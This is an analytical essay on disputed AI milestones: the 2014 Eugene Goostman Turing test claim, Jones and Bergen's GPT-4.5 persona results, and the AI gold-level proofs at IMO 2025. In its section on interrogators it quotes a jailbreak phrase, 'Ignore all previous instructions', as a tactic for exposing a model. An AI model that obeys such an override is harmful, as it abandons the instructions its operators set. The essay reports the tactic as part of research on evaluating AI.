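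One of the 30 judges, the science writer Bennie Mols, wrote in Communications of the ACM that he easily caught one chatbot when it mentioned its "makers". Other critics, including Aaronson, tried Eugene online and found it hopeless. Warwick and Shah object that someone who already knows a witness is a program is not taking a Turing test. They cite a group led by an Oxford philosopher that took part in nine tests in 2008 and reported that telling humans from machines was easy, although it had been right in only five. That is a good reason to distrust confident critics, but it doesn't show that Eugene would have done well against people who knew what to ask.

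The University of Reading had at first called Eugene a "supercomputer". Shanahan objected that it was a chatbot that scanned for keywords and pulled stock replies from a database. The university changed the word to "computer programme" and added a note about the correction. The mistake made the achievement sound grander but did not affect the result, because Turing's test depends on the conversation, not the size of the machine.

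Shanahan disputed the claim that Goostman was first, pointing to PARRY, a chatbot that in 1972 fooled 48% of psychiatrists into thinking it was a person with schizophrenia, a persona that also excused strange answers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* recalled an earlier claim that Cleverbot had passed, from an event where people rated even the real humans as human only 63% of the time. Warwick anticipated such objections in the announcement, arguing that the 2014 event had more side-by-side tests than any before it, independent verification and, most importantly, no restriction on topics. These conditions set it apart from the early Loebner contests, but they don't establish that Goostman passed, and Jones and Bergen name GPT-4.5 as the first system to do so.

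### The verdict under each reading

| Criterion | Eugene's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 game: the interrogator is wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman | The organisers ran no man–woman games | Not tested |
| Turing's forecast as a pass mark, with "unsure" counted for the machine | 10 of 30 (33%) | Met by this panel, about 14 years after Turing's date; unproven for interrogators in general |
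| The university's announced rule: judges mistake the machine for a human more than 30% of the time | 6 of 30 (20%) | Not met |
| Turing's 1952 broadcast: a "considerable proportion" of a non-expert jury fooled | 6 or 10 of 30, in a three-party test with some experts | Arguable, since Turing gave no figure |
| Win rate of at least 50%, as Jones and Bergen require | Between 10% and 33%, by estimate | Not met |

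The case for a pass depends on treating the forecast as a pass mark and counting an unsure judge as a deceived one. Both choices are defensible, so the 2014 claim belongs among the disputed challenges, but it is hard to justify recording 2014 as the year a machine passed. Leeds Beckett University (2014) took a middle position, allowing that Eugene had passed "in some form" by satisfying a third of the people who talked to it. Shah herself later wrote for Cambridge University Press that the test had not been passed "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

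## Did GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test in 2025?

GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute, three-party Turing test under a rule its testers had recorded in advance, but it passed reliably only when they told it what kind of person to pretend to be. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen announced the result in March 2025 in a preprint called *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They narrowed the title to "a standard three-party Turing test" before the journal PNAS published the work in May 2026. They documented the games well, so the main open question is whether the test conditions were the right ones.

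### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator's screen looked like a messaging app with two conversations side by side. The interrogator wrote first in each conversation, and the two sides then took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters.

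After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators had to say which witness was human, how confident they were and why. Unlike the judges of Eugene Goostman in 2014, they could not answer "unsure". Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes, so an interrogator sent each witness about four messages.

The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The three language models all received a basic prompt telling them they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the instructions that human players saw, recent news, and facts that any participant would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses offered that term.

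In some games, Jones and Bergen prompted the model to act as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both with and without the persona, and GPT-4o only without it.

Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments by filing their hypotheses in a public archive beforehand, so they could not pick a convenient pass mark later. They also posted the anonymised transcripts, which other researchers have started to use. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of the conversations into a test of how well AI models can tell which witness was the machine.

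### The win rates

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real person in 73% of games. Without the persona, its win rate was 36%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
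| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

(The combined rates are the ones that Jones and Bergen report. Two of them differ by less than a point from what the counts give.)

Every system did worse against the undergraduates, possibly because the students had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. Even so, the undergraduates chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

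### Why a pass means finding no difference

If interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, they will pick the machine as the human about half the time. No experiment can prove that this rate is exactly 50%, so Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing unless its rate was significantly below 50%, meaning so low that random guessing would rarely produce it.

This rule makes it easier to pass in a small experiment than in a large one. Prolific participants picked GPT-4.5 without the persona in 32 of 76 games, or 42%. That is not significantly below 50%, so GPT-4.5 passed by this rule, but it would have failed with the same share over 110 games. LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is also weak. It won 49 of 108 games with the persona, which could plausibly have come from a true rate as low as 36%, at which interrogators would be right nearly two times in three.

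Careless judges also make the test easier to pass. If every interrogator guessed at random, any machine would score about 50% and pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Its win rate was significantly below 50% in both populations, so the interrogators as a whole were not just guessing.

ELIZA's 23% win rate also limits how much guessing there could have been. If half of all verdicts had been coin tosses, ELIZA would have won about 25% of its games from those alone. A good deal of carelessness is still possible, however. If 40% of verdicts were guesses and attentive interrogators picked a hypothetical machine only 30% of the time, it would win 38% of its games, which might well count as a pass in a small experiment.

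None of this undermines the main result for GPT-4.5, because guessing pulls a win rate towards 50% and so cannot raise one to 73%. With the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both populations. If some interrogators were careless, it probably fooled the attentive ones at an even higher rate.

### The same games under other pass marks

People have proposed several pass marks for the Turing test. The table shows how many of the six systems would meet each one in these games, counting each combination of model and prompt as a separate system.

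| Pass mark | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate above 30% | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Not significantly below 50% | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| At least 50% | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Significantly above 50% | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

On the combined figures, four systems exceed the 30% mark that the University of Reading used in 2014: GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, each with and without the persona. Only the two with the persona do not fall significantly below 50% in either population. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona is significantly above 50% in both, and Jones and Bergen know of nobody who had previously required a machine to beat humans in this way. The number of systems that pass is therefore four, two or one, depending on the mark. The choice of interrogators matters about as much, because under every mark in the table twice as many systems pass with Prolific participants as with undergraduates.

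The 30% mark looks too low to be useful. ELIZA won 27% of its games on Prolific, and a program with that win rate would have about a 29% chance of matching or beating the score that made Eugene Goostman famous, which was ten interrogators fooled out of 30.

Turing's comparison requires knowing how often men succeed at imitating women, which Jones and Bergen did not measure. Temtsin and colleagues did measure it, in the New Zealand experiment that followed Turing's instructions closely. Their interrogators correctly identified the man in 16 of 37 games, so the men succeeded 57% of the time. If that figure is the pass mark, GPT-4.5 with the persona passes easily, while LLaMa's combined 56% falls just short.

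The comparison is rough, because the men played without a time limit and 37 games cannot show that their true success rate differs from 50%. For that reason, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that testers could use 50% as the threshold and skip the man–woman games. The strictest followers of Turing's paper therefore support Jones and Bergen's choice of 50%.

### The persona prompt

The most serious objection is that people told GPT-4.5 how to seem human. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA also runs on rules a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting to being an AI. They add that a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a persona prompt, and that this would hardly change the conclusion.

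The answer depends largely on whether the test-taker was GPT-4.5 alone or GPT-4.5 together with its instructions. If the instructions are included, Jones and Bergen built a machine that passed, and Turing always assumed that somebody would program the machine to play well. If it was GPT-4.5 alone, the persona counts as human help, and the fair comparison is with the basic prompt, which already stated the goal and supplied useful background. With that prompt, GPT-4.5 failed against the undergraduates and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either population.

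Jones and Bergen accept that this failure is significant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Turing's game doesn't require that ability, though a declared challenge reasonably could.

Temtsin and colleagues had raised a related complaint about an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which the prompt asked GPT-4 to be young, concise, slangy and prone to spelling mistakes. They thought this persona strongly resembled Eugene Goostman and suspected that it explained the pass. The three-party format of the GPT-4.5 test weakens the comparison. A judge might excuse Goostman, presented as a boy from Odessa, for knowing little, but such an excuse is less useful when a real person is answering the same judge at the same time.

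Jones and Bergen seem to go too far when they argue that a machine cannot win on simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the person beside it. If interrogators expect an AI to be formal and polite, slang could be enough to beat a human who happens to write formally. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. The most common kind of reason for a verdict was the witness's style of language, in 27% of cases.

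The machine in the New Zealand experiment also had a persona. GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to pose as a University of Canterbury student with a unisex name and to answer in no more than two sentences of formal language. It was also supposed to make frequent grammatical errors and seldom ask questions back. Even so, almost every interrogator identified it as the machine.

This does not contradict the result for GPT-4.5. In Jones and Bergen's games, GPT-4o, another of OpenAI's older models, also lost about four times in five without a persona. The two experiments differ in the model, the character, the setting and the length of the games, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Testing the same current model with both the slangy and the formal character would help show how much the character matters.

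### Longer conversations

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that a five-minute limit stops interrogators from probing as far as they want. When they let interrogators take as long as they liked, games with a machine lasted 14 minutes on average and man–woman games 24. Only four of the 74 games finished within five minutes. Interrogators were no more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones, but nearly all of them caught the machine, so extra time could have improved accuracy only slightly. For tests that use 50% as the pass mark, Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes.

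Jones and Bergen's third experiment, added after the preprint, falls just inside that range. In it, 205 participants from Prolific played 396 games, all for the full 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa with the persona won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed, and GPT-5's rate was only marginally above 50% by the usual statistical standard.

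The experiment shows that a pass does not depend on a five-minute limit, but not that GPT-4.5 would have passed in 15-minute games, because it never played them. The extra time may have helped interrogators. On Prolific, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be due to chance. But within the five-minute games, interrogators were also more accurate against LLaMa when the conversation went on longer.

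GPT-5 scored 59%, well below GPT-4.5's 76% on the same platform. The model, the time limit and the participants had all changed, and people had had more time to get used to chatbots, so the drop has no single obvious cause. Jones and Bergen suggest trying sessions of an hour or more, which would be closer to the two hours per candidate in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager.

### The people whom GPT-4.5 beat

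Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, whereas they would have done so about half the time if they could not tell the two apart. Reversing each verdict would have identified the real human 73% of the time. In that sense, interrogators could distinguish GPT-4.5 from a human, but they were usually wrong about which was which.

Jones and Bergen recognise that somebody might call it a failure when interrogators choose the machine over the real person most of the time. They reply that people differ in how human they seem, so interrogators comparing two people might well prefer one of them most of the time. A machine would then only have to seem more human than most people do. Turing's wording supports them, since a machine that fools interrogators more often than a man does exceeds what Turing required.

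The experimenters gave GPT-4.5 a character they had selected because it worked, but the human witnesses had no such preparation and were just trying to come across as human. Jones and Bergen concede that the humans might have done equally well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They ran no games between two humans, coached or otherwise, so it is hard to tell how much of the 73% came from GPT-4.5's skill and how much from unconvincing people.

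Temtsin and colleagues describe a two-party experiment from 2024 in which interrogators recognised human witnesses as human only 67% of the time. Coaching the witnesses might raise that figure. It would also make the test stricter than Turing's, since he asked the human witness to help the interrogator but did not require the witness to be an expert at doing so.

### Who asked the questions

The interrogators were students or members of the public who, according to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, received flat pay or course credit, so they earned nothing extra for being right. Turing wanted non-experts in his 1952 version of the test, and these conditions resemble those in which people meet strangers online. But they leave open whether motivated or skilled interrogators would have identified GPT-4.5 as a machine.

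In Jones and Bergen's exit survey, people who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at finding the human. This is some evidence that a better-informed public would not have reached a different result. It is weaker evidence about specialists, and Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for accuracy, and letting people practise with feedback.

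The questions interrogators asked may matter more than who the interrogators were. They made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, though Turing's sample questions included a sum and a chess problem. A game could involve several approaches.

The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message like "Ignore all previous instructions" that is designed to make a model abandon its instructions. Few people tried either approach, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Still, an expert would surely know these tricks, so the lay interrogators probably made the test easier for GPT-4.5 than specialists would have.

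A weaker objection is that interrogators neglected hard questions. They were free to ask about mathematics, but many may have decided that computers are now too good at it for such questions to help identify the human. When interrogators picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific participants and were more accurate, but they also did better with almost every other approach. The lack of reasoning questions is more relevant to whether the test measures intelligence than to whether GPT-4.5 passed it.

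### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues reached a more cautious verdict in a far larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They collected 72,191 judgements from 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tests covered six tasks, and most of the judgements were about tasks other than conversation, such as writing captions for pictures, naming a word associated with another word, and deciding where to look in an image. A judge usually saw one finished answer and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

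The preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports 11,265 responses in its conversation task, from judges who read chats between two speakers and labelled each as human or machine. They correctly labelled humans 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. The average is about 57%, where 50% would mean that judges could not tell the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI was close to passing in the conditions they examined, but had not quite done so.

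Their 57% is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's win rate. It averages over several models, some much older, such as GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot. The judges also couldn't ask their own questions, and the freedom to do so is much of what makes Turing's game difficult. When Zhang and colleagues ran a live version, in which a judge questioned a human and a machine, the judges were right every time.

One of the preprint's headings states that AI agents still fail an online Turing test, but the perfect score behind that claim comes from ten conversations averaging two and a half exchanges each. The machine was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes identified itself as an AI. In three of the ten conversations, the human was pretending to be a machine, so only seven resembled Turing's game. A follow-up with 28 participants and 188 trials used Meta's Llama-3-70B with its safeguards switched off. This time the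 judges made some mistakes, but they improved as the conversations grew longer, which fits hints of the same pattern in Jones and Bergen's data.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who spotted machine-written answers more often than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. Ordinary judges who practised with feedback improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Experts therefore seem to have an advantage, at least when reading finished text. It is unknown whether this advantage would be enough to bring GPT-4.5's 73% below half in a live game.

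Simple computer programs trained on examples were often better judges than people, and easily outperformed them at telling human captions and word associations from machine ones. A machine can therefore fool most people and still leave statistical traces that a program can detect. These traces don't affect a pass in Turing's game, where the interrogator is a person, but they are a reason to be careful with the word "indistinguishable".

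### Tests in 2026

Later experiments have given mixed results, largely because they changed the conditions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a preregistered test in Finnish, which its researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, and the model passed. With so few games, the result is also consistent with judges being right about two thirds of the time when they reach a decision. It suggests, but does not establish, that a model can pass in languages other than English.

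In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), several humans and AI agents talked together in group chats, and people judged which participants were human and which were AI with 72% accuracy. The AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. The AI agents also acted as judges, and they found it hard to spot one another even though their prompts described the task as a Turing test. At least one of the models was very small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters compared with 405 billion for Jones and Bergen's LLaMa.

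Speech was even harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and listeners judged them human between 0% and 38% of the time, depending on the system and the language. They judged real speakers human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Turing's game excludes voices, so failing this test does not count against passing his, but it would matter for a challenge that required a convincing telephone call.

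In none of these experiments did expert interrogators question a current model with a well-chosen persona for an hour or more. *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026) added GPT-4 and GPT-5 as interrogators, but again recruited its human interrogators from Prolific. As of December 2026, the strongest objections to the 2025 result are therefore mostly untested.

### Which date to record

Someone who accepts a two-party test could date the first pass to May 2024, when interrogators judged GPT-4 with a persona to be human 54% of the time. But they judged real people human 67% of the time in the same experiment, so GPT-4 was less convincing than a person. A three-party test avoids this problem because the interrogator compares the human and the machine directly.

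That makes March 2025 the better date for the game most people have in mind, five minutes of typed messages with lay interrogators. The May 2026 publication added the 15-minute games, but the GPT-4.5 result was already public. The entry should list the persona prompt as one of the conditions. If a challenge requires a model to work out for itself how to pass as human, GPT-4.5 clearly failed with the San Diego undergraduates, and Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-5 without the persona.

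## Did AI win a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad?

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced proofs good enough for a gold-medal score. Neither was a contestant, so neither won a medal. The companies ran the attempts in private and published little about how much computing power or help the models had, so it is harder to say whether either model did what a gold-medal student does.

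### How students earn their points

Students attempt problems 1 to 3 on the first day and 4 to 6 on the second, and the last problem of each day is usually the hardest. An incomplete solution may earn a few of a problem's seven points. Before the contest, the Jury approves a marking scheme for each problem. According to the IMO's regulations, the team's leaders and the coordinators assess each script separately against the scheme, then meet to agree on a score. Organisers generally refuse requests for extra time or a computer to write on, even from students with special needs.

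Partial credit is harder to get than outsiders tend to assume. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, discussed the marking in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat server. He said that team leaders plead for points by finding something in a student's script that vaguely resembles the marking scheme, and that coordinators are supposed to resist. He added that the most obvious ideas on problems 3 and 6 may earn nothing.

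In 2025 the cut-off for gold was 35 points, and 67 students reached it, about a tenth of the field. Forty-six of them scored exactly 35. Since the IMO doesn't break ties, a cut-off of 36 would have left 21 gold medallists. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models also scored 35, with full marks on five problems and no points on the sixth. Losing one point on any of the five proofs would have reduced either model's score to 34, which earned silver.

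### One point short in 2024

In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of the gold cut-off. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4. Only five of the 609 students solved problem 6. Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers marked the systems' solutions, and Google DeepMind announced the result in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

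The systems had a good deal of help. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions" with a certain property, a language model with programming tools proposed hundreds of candidate answers (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove those that remained. Each of its three successful proofs took two to three days, as it generated variations of the problem and trained on them.

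Under the students' time limit, the systems would have scored 7 points, which earns a student an honourable mention, not a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translation, but AlphaProof solved nothing in four and a half hours. More computers might have shortened the days AlphaProof needed, but on the machines DeepMind used, the silver depended on the extra time.

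In Jiang's discussion, Ralph Furman argued that DeepMind had "morally" earned gold, because any student who solved those four problems would have picked up at least one point on the other two. Myers's remarks about partial credit were a reply to this argument. Unlike a student, AlphaProof usually produces either a complete proof or nothing that a marker could reward. The result still fell short of the gold cut-off, and DeepMind didn't claim otherwise.

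### The announcements of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, the day of the closing ceremony. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said an experimental language model had followed the same rules as human contestants. It had two 4.5-hour sessions, read the official problem statements, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists independently marked each proof, then agreed unanimously on a score. *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), another discussion on the Lean server, records that the model scored zero on problem 6. Wei said the model had produced no solution and had "known" it lacked a correct one.

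Google DeepMind followed on 21 July, when Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems within the four-and-a-half-hour limit. It too worked from the official statements and wrote in ordinary language, so this time no expert had to translate the problems or the answers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Google's model also had no tools or internet access. IMO coordinators marked the model's answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and called them "a gold medal score".

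Dolinar had been more guarded two days earlier. In the IMO's closing-day statement, which Jiang's first discussion quotes, he said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say only that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. SpaceDaily reported the same warning, and Google included a similar one in its own announcement, noting that the IMO had checked its answers but not its system or processes.

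Dolinar's two statements are compatible. He vouched for Google's proofs and declined to vouch for how Google got them.

### Were the companies supposed to wait?

The timing of the announcements was also disputed. Myers reported that the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, was happy for him to share the general feeling of the Jury and coordinators that announcing AI results before the closing party was rude and inappropriate. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

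Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account. He said OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a formal version of the contest, using Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and according to Brown nobody offered it that option.

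Both accounts may be accurate. If OpenAI wasn't at the meeting, it could have kept its promise to one board member without knowing what the other companies had agreed. It could also have asked more people. Google also announced its result a week before 28 July, but Demis Hassabis, its AI chief, said it had permission. Harmonic, a smaller company, published its own result on the 28th.

None of this affects anybody's score, but the hurry did affect the marking. In *IMO 2025*, a blog post from July 2025, one of the contest's volunteer graders recalls that employees of an AI company brought laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader blames the rush on OpenAI's announcement, which came less than an hour after the students received their medals.

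### Who marked the proofs

On 28 June, more than two weeks before the contest, Myers had set out how he thought an AI's work should be marked. The coordinators who marked students' work on the same problems should mark the AI's too, and the AI should choose which of its attempts to submit, with a limit on how much it could hand in. Kevin Buzzard made much the same points that day. Neither of them knew the results, so they can't be accused of inventing the rules afterwards to deny the companies a gold.

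OpenAI did not meet the first of these conditions. It chose its own markers, and Myers doubted that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed its proofs. The markers were former medallists, who can recognise a correct solution, but they did not have the confidential marking schemes and knew whose work they were marking.

Google's marking is harder to assess. Luong and Lockhart wrote that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the criteria used for students. *IMO 2025*, a post by a grader, calls any such claim a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators is different from marking through channels that all the officials in charge have endorsed. The post doesn't name Google, and the grader may not have known what the company had arranged with Dolinar. The objection is still fair, because coordinators decide a student's mark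 through discussion and compare it with other scripts to keep the standard the same, and nobody has described a similar process for Gemini's proofs.

A complete and correct proof gets seven points under any sensible marking scheme, so better marking could have changed the score only if a proof had a gap. Markers would then have had to decide whether to deduct one point or five. Because the total was exactly 35, even the smallest deduction would have lost the gold. If a strict coordinator had a 5% chance of finding something to deduct on each of the five proofs, the chance of keeping all 35 points would be about 77%.

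This worry applies more to OpenAI's proofs, which are oddly terse and sometimes read like private notes. One participant in Jiang's first discussion could not understand them and thought the score would depend on how generous the marker was, but Dolinar reported that the graders found Google's proofs clear and mostly easy to follow. Both companies published their proofs, so others have been able to check them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), which is otherwise unimpressed by the results, credits both models with solving the five problems "without a single logical gap". That is good evidence that OpenAI's markers weren't being generous.

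### Tao's argument about test conditions

The best-known objection concerns the contest's format rather than its marking. The mathematician Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, asked what would happen if a team leader could change the format. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, or rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. The students might have textbooks, calculators, proof-checking software and the internet. All six might work on the same problem together and share their failed approaches, while the leader steered them away from bad ideas. The leader might then submit only the best of their six solutions or, if none was good, withdraw the team so that nobody knew it had taken part.

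The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not always win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these altered rules. Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless the test is controlled and the competing teams did not choose its method. He also said that he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the contest, and that he was not singling out any one company.

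Gold-level proofs were a real achievement under almost any conditions, since most teenagers would score nothing even with a week, a library and help from five friends. Tao did not dispute this. His argument is about what a score can be compared with, and it still holds because the format can move a strong competitor from bronze to gold.

DeepMind's 2024 entry involved at least two of Tao's changes, the extra days and the rewritten problems, and DeepMind disclosed both. The 2025 entries from OpenAI and Google used neither. The remaining questions about the 2025 entries mostly concern things outsiders could not see.

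### Computing power

The students' time limit does little to limit a machine, because a company can run thousands of chips in parallel and do years' worth of computing in an afternoon. Tao compared this to a team leader putting the students in a time machine, so that they have months to work while four and a half hours pass in the exam room.

Hubert and colleagues tested how AlphaProof's results on past IMO problems, excluding geometry, changed with the amount of computing. It solved 33% of the problems with two minutes on one chip per problem, 44% with 12 hours on one chip, and 58% with an average of 500 days of chip time per problem, including training on variations of each problem. The largest amount of computing is 360,000 times the smallest. About 2,700 chips could complete it in four and a half hours if they shared the work perfectly, but in practice they couldn't.

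These percentages don't apply to OpenAI's and Google's models, which work differently, but they do show that a score leaves out important information when the computing budget is unknown. Brown said that OpenAI's model thinks for hours, and neither company said how many chips it had used.

With less computation, the models might well have failed problem 1 first, though it was the easiest for people. The problem concerns lines covering a triangle of points. A person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, then remove that line, leaving a smaller version of the same problem. The models used paragraphs of algebra instead, and Epoch AI's analyst guesses that they needed extra thinking time to find that approach. Without problem 1, they would have scored 28 points.

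### Choosing among many attempts

*AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician's article in Scientific American, singles out "best-of-n" selection, in which a system makes many attempts and submits only the best. A model with a 30% chance of solving each of five problems in a single attempt would solve all five in about one contest in 400. If it could make ten attempts at each problem, and something reliably picked out a correct proof whenever there was one, it would solve all five 87% of the time.

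It matters who chooses the solution to submit, because employees who read a hundred attempts and pick the best are supplying mathematical judgement that the model may lack. A model that makes the choice itself is doing roughly what a student does when filling several sheets with rough work and handing in one solution. Myers's rules allowed a model to choose but did not allow its developers to choose for it.

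Google's model used what the company calls parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. OpenAI said little about its setup. According to Epoch AI, each model could submit only one answer per problem, and neither company's announcement suggests that people picked the answers. If each model chose its one answer without human help, both companies kept to the spirit of Myers's second condition. The IMO could not check this, and a company that had cheated would presumably not have said so in its announcement.

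Companies can also select which results to report by keeping quiet about failures. The IMO publishes students' scores, including the zeros, while a company can try the problems in private and never disclose its score. Buzzard worried about this in June. In the same discussion, Patrick Massot, another mathematician, reported that the AlphaProof team had said a gold in 2025 would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot thought the team might be bluffing. But a company that reasons this way has a strong incentive to enter secretly and decide afterwards whether to disclose that it took part.

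Luck is a poor explanation for the gold-level scores in 2025, although it can produce one when several companies try. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance, there would be a 67% chance that at least one had a gold-level score to announce. But OpenAI, Google and Harmonic used different methods and all solved the same five problems, which suggests that the best systems could solve those five but not the sixth.

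### Prompts and reference material

Besides the problems, Google gave its model instructions with general hints on how to approach IMO problems, and access to a selected collection of high-quality solutions to mathematical problems.

General advice seems harmless, since coaches give students plenty of it and some contestants train for thousands of hours. A hint about a particular problem might give a model an unfair advantage, even if it were only a few words long. For example, a person solves Problem 1 by induction, reducing each case to a smaller one, so a prompt that merely suggested induction would point the model towards the step that language models found hard. Google described its hints as general, and I see no reason to doubt it, but outsiders can't read them.

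Luong and Lockhart's wording leaves unclear whether Google used the collection of solutions only for training or also let the model consult it during the attempt. The difference matters because students can spend years practicing on old problems, but the IMO does not allow them to bring notes into the exam room. OpenAI also trained its model on selected mathematical data, but Brown said that the model could not look anything up while it worked.

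### What public models could do

Public models did much worse on the same problems. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, tried several on the 2025 IMO. None scored above 13 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had noted that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest.

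For each answer that MathArena marked, those models had already written 32 candidates and picked one by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. This reportedly helped a good deal, but even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 22 points short of gold. Generating many attempts is of limited use when few of them are right and the model can't reliably judge which ones are.

Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better when prompted to check and correct its own proofs over repeated rounds, solving five of the six problems. An early version of the prompts suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. Huang and Yang wrote the prompts after the problems were public, and Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the result.

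Even with those reservations, the result illustrates Tao's argument well. The same model, with no extra training, performed either far below gold or level with it, depending on what people built around the model. As with GPT-4.5 and its persona prompt, the verdict depends on whether the test-taker is the model alone or the model with its instructions.

### The formal proofs

Two other companies submitted proofs that a computer could check, which leaves little room to dispute the marking. Their attempts still differed from the students' conditions in other ways.

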